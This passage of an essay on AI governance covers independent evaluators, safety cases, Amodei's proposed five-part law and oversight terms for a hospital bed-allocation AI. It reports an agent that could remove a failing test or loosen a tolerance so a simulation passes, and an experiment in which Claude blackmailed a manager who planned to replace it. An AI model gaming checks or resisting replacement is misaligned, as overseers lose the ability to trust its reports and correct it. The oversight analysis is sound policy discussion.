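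These assessors can probably publish their findings more freely than most consultants a company hires. Comparing them to bank examiners still overstates their independence, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing mistake. And companies replace their models so often that a late report may describe one that few people still use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding. If that money came from a common pool, evaluators would have less reason to please the company they were assessing.

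DeBardeleben wants a similar separation inside AI systems, so that the process that proposes an action is never the only one that approves and audits it. Claude Code partly does this by having a separate AI review each command, but Anthropic makes both AIs.

### Permission before use and Amodei's proposals

Some AI companies now require their own internal approval before proceeding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse. Writing the argument down is useful even if nobody outside the company reads it, but a company that judges its own safety case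 has a conflict of interest because it loses money if it rejects the case.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework in which a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test models before release. The center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. Congress abolished a similar deadline rule for drugs in 1962. The institute also suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry.

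On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would have five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model, and the government could block its release or further training through a defined legal process.
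3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
5. The law would also moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. But he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that ignored the rules could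 endanger the public.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would bend regulation to suit the companies it covers. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. A revenue threshold like New York's would largely answer this objection but would leave small developers unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those people can download and alter.

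Some critics who favour regulation don't trust AI companies to write it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejected Trump's view that no regulation is needed but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Doctors' campaign for licensing raised their incomes but also closed some terrible medical schools, which suggests that both sides may be partly right. Amodei's self-interest is a reason to have other people write the details, but it doesn't show that mandatory testing is a bad idea.

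Congress has passed none of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto it. Even if all five parts became law, they would mainly regulate developers, so a hospital could still let a thoroughly tested model decide admissions and stop checking its decisions.

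### How AI differs from a banker or a doctor

A doctor deciding whether to hide a mistake knows she may lose her licence if she does. DeBardeleben argues that AI lacks this restraint. In his example, an agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the test that reveals the fault. A scientist who did this would risk her career, but the agent has no career to protect, although people can retrain it or shut it down afterwards.

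He considers the reply that nobody punishes an autopilot either, and that holding the manufacturer and the airline responsible is enough. He partly agrees, but thinks an organisation's liability helps only if it leads to controls that work before the AI acts. He also warns against giving AI a stake in its own survival, because it might then resist shutdown or hide its defects. The experiment in which Claude blackmailed a manager who planned to replace it makes this warning more believable. But for years the threat of losing a licence did not protect babies at Bristol, so the restraint that AI lacks may be weaker than it looks.

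An override is harder to use against a system that acts quickly. Parliament can take weeks to consider an order overruling the Bank of England, because a committee that sets interest rates every few weeks can take only limited action in that time. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took over several days, which is more than one a minute. Limits on what such an agent can access therefore have to be in place before it starts.

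When many hospitals use copies of the same AI system, they all share its blind spots, but they can also combine their records to find a fault that none would notice alone, provided the supplier's contract lets them share the data.

Private ownership also makes AI harder to control than a central bank. A company can change its system without asking the legislature and can treat the system's workings as a trade secret. The public can at least hold an owner responsible, but *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers what happens if a system has no identifiable owner. An automated newsletter could keep publishing and collecting payments after everyone had lost track of who owned it, and AI agents could create other agents without a person telling them to. Fagan thinks property law could assign new owners, if necessary by rewarding whoever takes control. This is a small problem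 today because most owners want their profits and identify themselves.

AI may also become better than anyone who checks it. This matters less when results are easy to verify. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives mathematical proofs as an example of work that people can delegate without much trust, and open-ended research as an example of work that needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Bed allocation falls between the two. A hospital can count deaths but can't see what would have happened to the same patient under a different decision. The paper also describes how junior staff may hesitate to question someone with much more experience and authority, a problem first named in aviation. Doctors could similarly hesitate to question a system that is usually right.

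In other respects AI is easier to check than a person. The hospital could take the records of 10,000 past patients, change only whether each one lived alone, and see how often the recommendation changed. Nobody could test a doctor that thoroughly, because she would get tired, remember earlier cases and notice what the test was about. An AI might recognise a test too, though probably less easily if the records were real. This test could have shown within a day that the system treated old people who live alone differently, or failed to take their situation into account, but it would not have shown whether they came to harm.

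A hospital can also replace software without waiting for anyone to retire. But the new product may run on the same underlying model and have the same blind spot, so the hospital should ask about this before buying. Overall, safeguards that depend on fear of punishment fit AI poorly, while those that depend on evidence could work better for AI than they did for doctors. That would happen only if someone outside the supplier has the data and the hospital can act on what they find.

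### Terms for an AI that allocates beds

Suppose the hospital could start again and set conditions before giving the system any authority. The hospital sees 60,000 emergency patients a year. As in the earlier example, the system makes the right decision for 93 patients in 100, compared with 85 for a doctor working alone. The figures below are illustrative.

| Term | What the hospital agrees | Main cost |
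|---|---|---|
| Goal | The board sets it as the fewest deaths and emergency returns within 30 days, wherever they happen, with separate figures for vulnerable groups | Staff time to trace patients; waiting times may suffer |
| Review date | After two years the system goes back to giving advice unless the board renews its authority | An independent report; perhaps a higher price from the supplier |
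| Override | A senior doctor can change any decision, and the board can suspend the system | Some changes will be wrong |
| Outcome audit | Doctors decide a random tenth of cases without seeing the system's answer | About 480 extra wrong decisions a year |
| Human fallback | Twelve senior staff remain able to run admissions | About $2.4 million a year |

The review date avoids the problem Texas had with its plumbers, because the hospital already knows who will make decisions if the board does nothing. This works only if the hospital has kept those people.

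The override could be the most harmful term if doctors used it carelessly. If they overruled the system in a random half of their disagreements with it, they would add more than 2,000 wrong decisions a year. The hospital should therefore follow up cases where doctors overruled the system as carefully as the rest.

The audit's drawback is that 6,000 patients a year would get a decision from a doctor instead of the system, and doctors are wrong 8 percentage points more often. That is hard to justify if the audit can't detect problems with the system, and one hospital may have too few patients to do so. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 old people who live alone each year, and that 4% of them die within 30 days when doctors decide but 5% when the system does. The hospital would need about 34,000 such patients, or 34 years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty similar hospitals that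 pooled their results would need about eight months. If the system doubled the death rate to 8%, one hospital could probably detect it in a little over two years.

Those fifty hospitals could let doctors decide only one case in 50. Each would then make about 96 extra wrong decisions a year instead of 480, but finding the smaller difference would take about three years. A hospital could also limit the sample to old people who live alone, which would affect only 100 patients a year, but only if it already suspected they were at risk. The random sample affects more patients because it is also meant to reveal problems that nobody has thought of.

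Twelve people are roughly enough to keep two on duty at all hours, allowing for holidays and illness. At $200,000 each, including benefits, they would cost $40 per emergency patient. They could also handle the audit cases, which would give each person about 500 decisions a year. Deciding one case in ten is poor preparation for running a whole department on a busy night, so the hospital might audit random shifts instead of random patients. The audit would then take longer, because the same crowding and staff affect all the patients on a shift.

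Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of closely monitoring an AI on critical work can make a person cheaper. A hospital that can't afford these safeguards could keep the system as an adviser and have doctors record their own judgement before seeing its advice. A hospital that pays for them will look less efficient than one that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong, so regulators or insurers would probably have to require them of every hospital.
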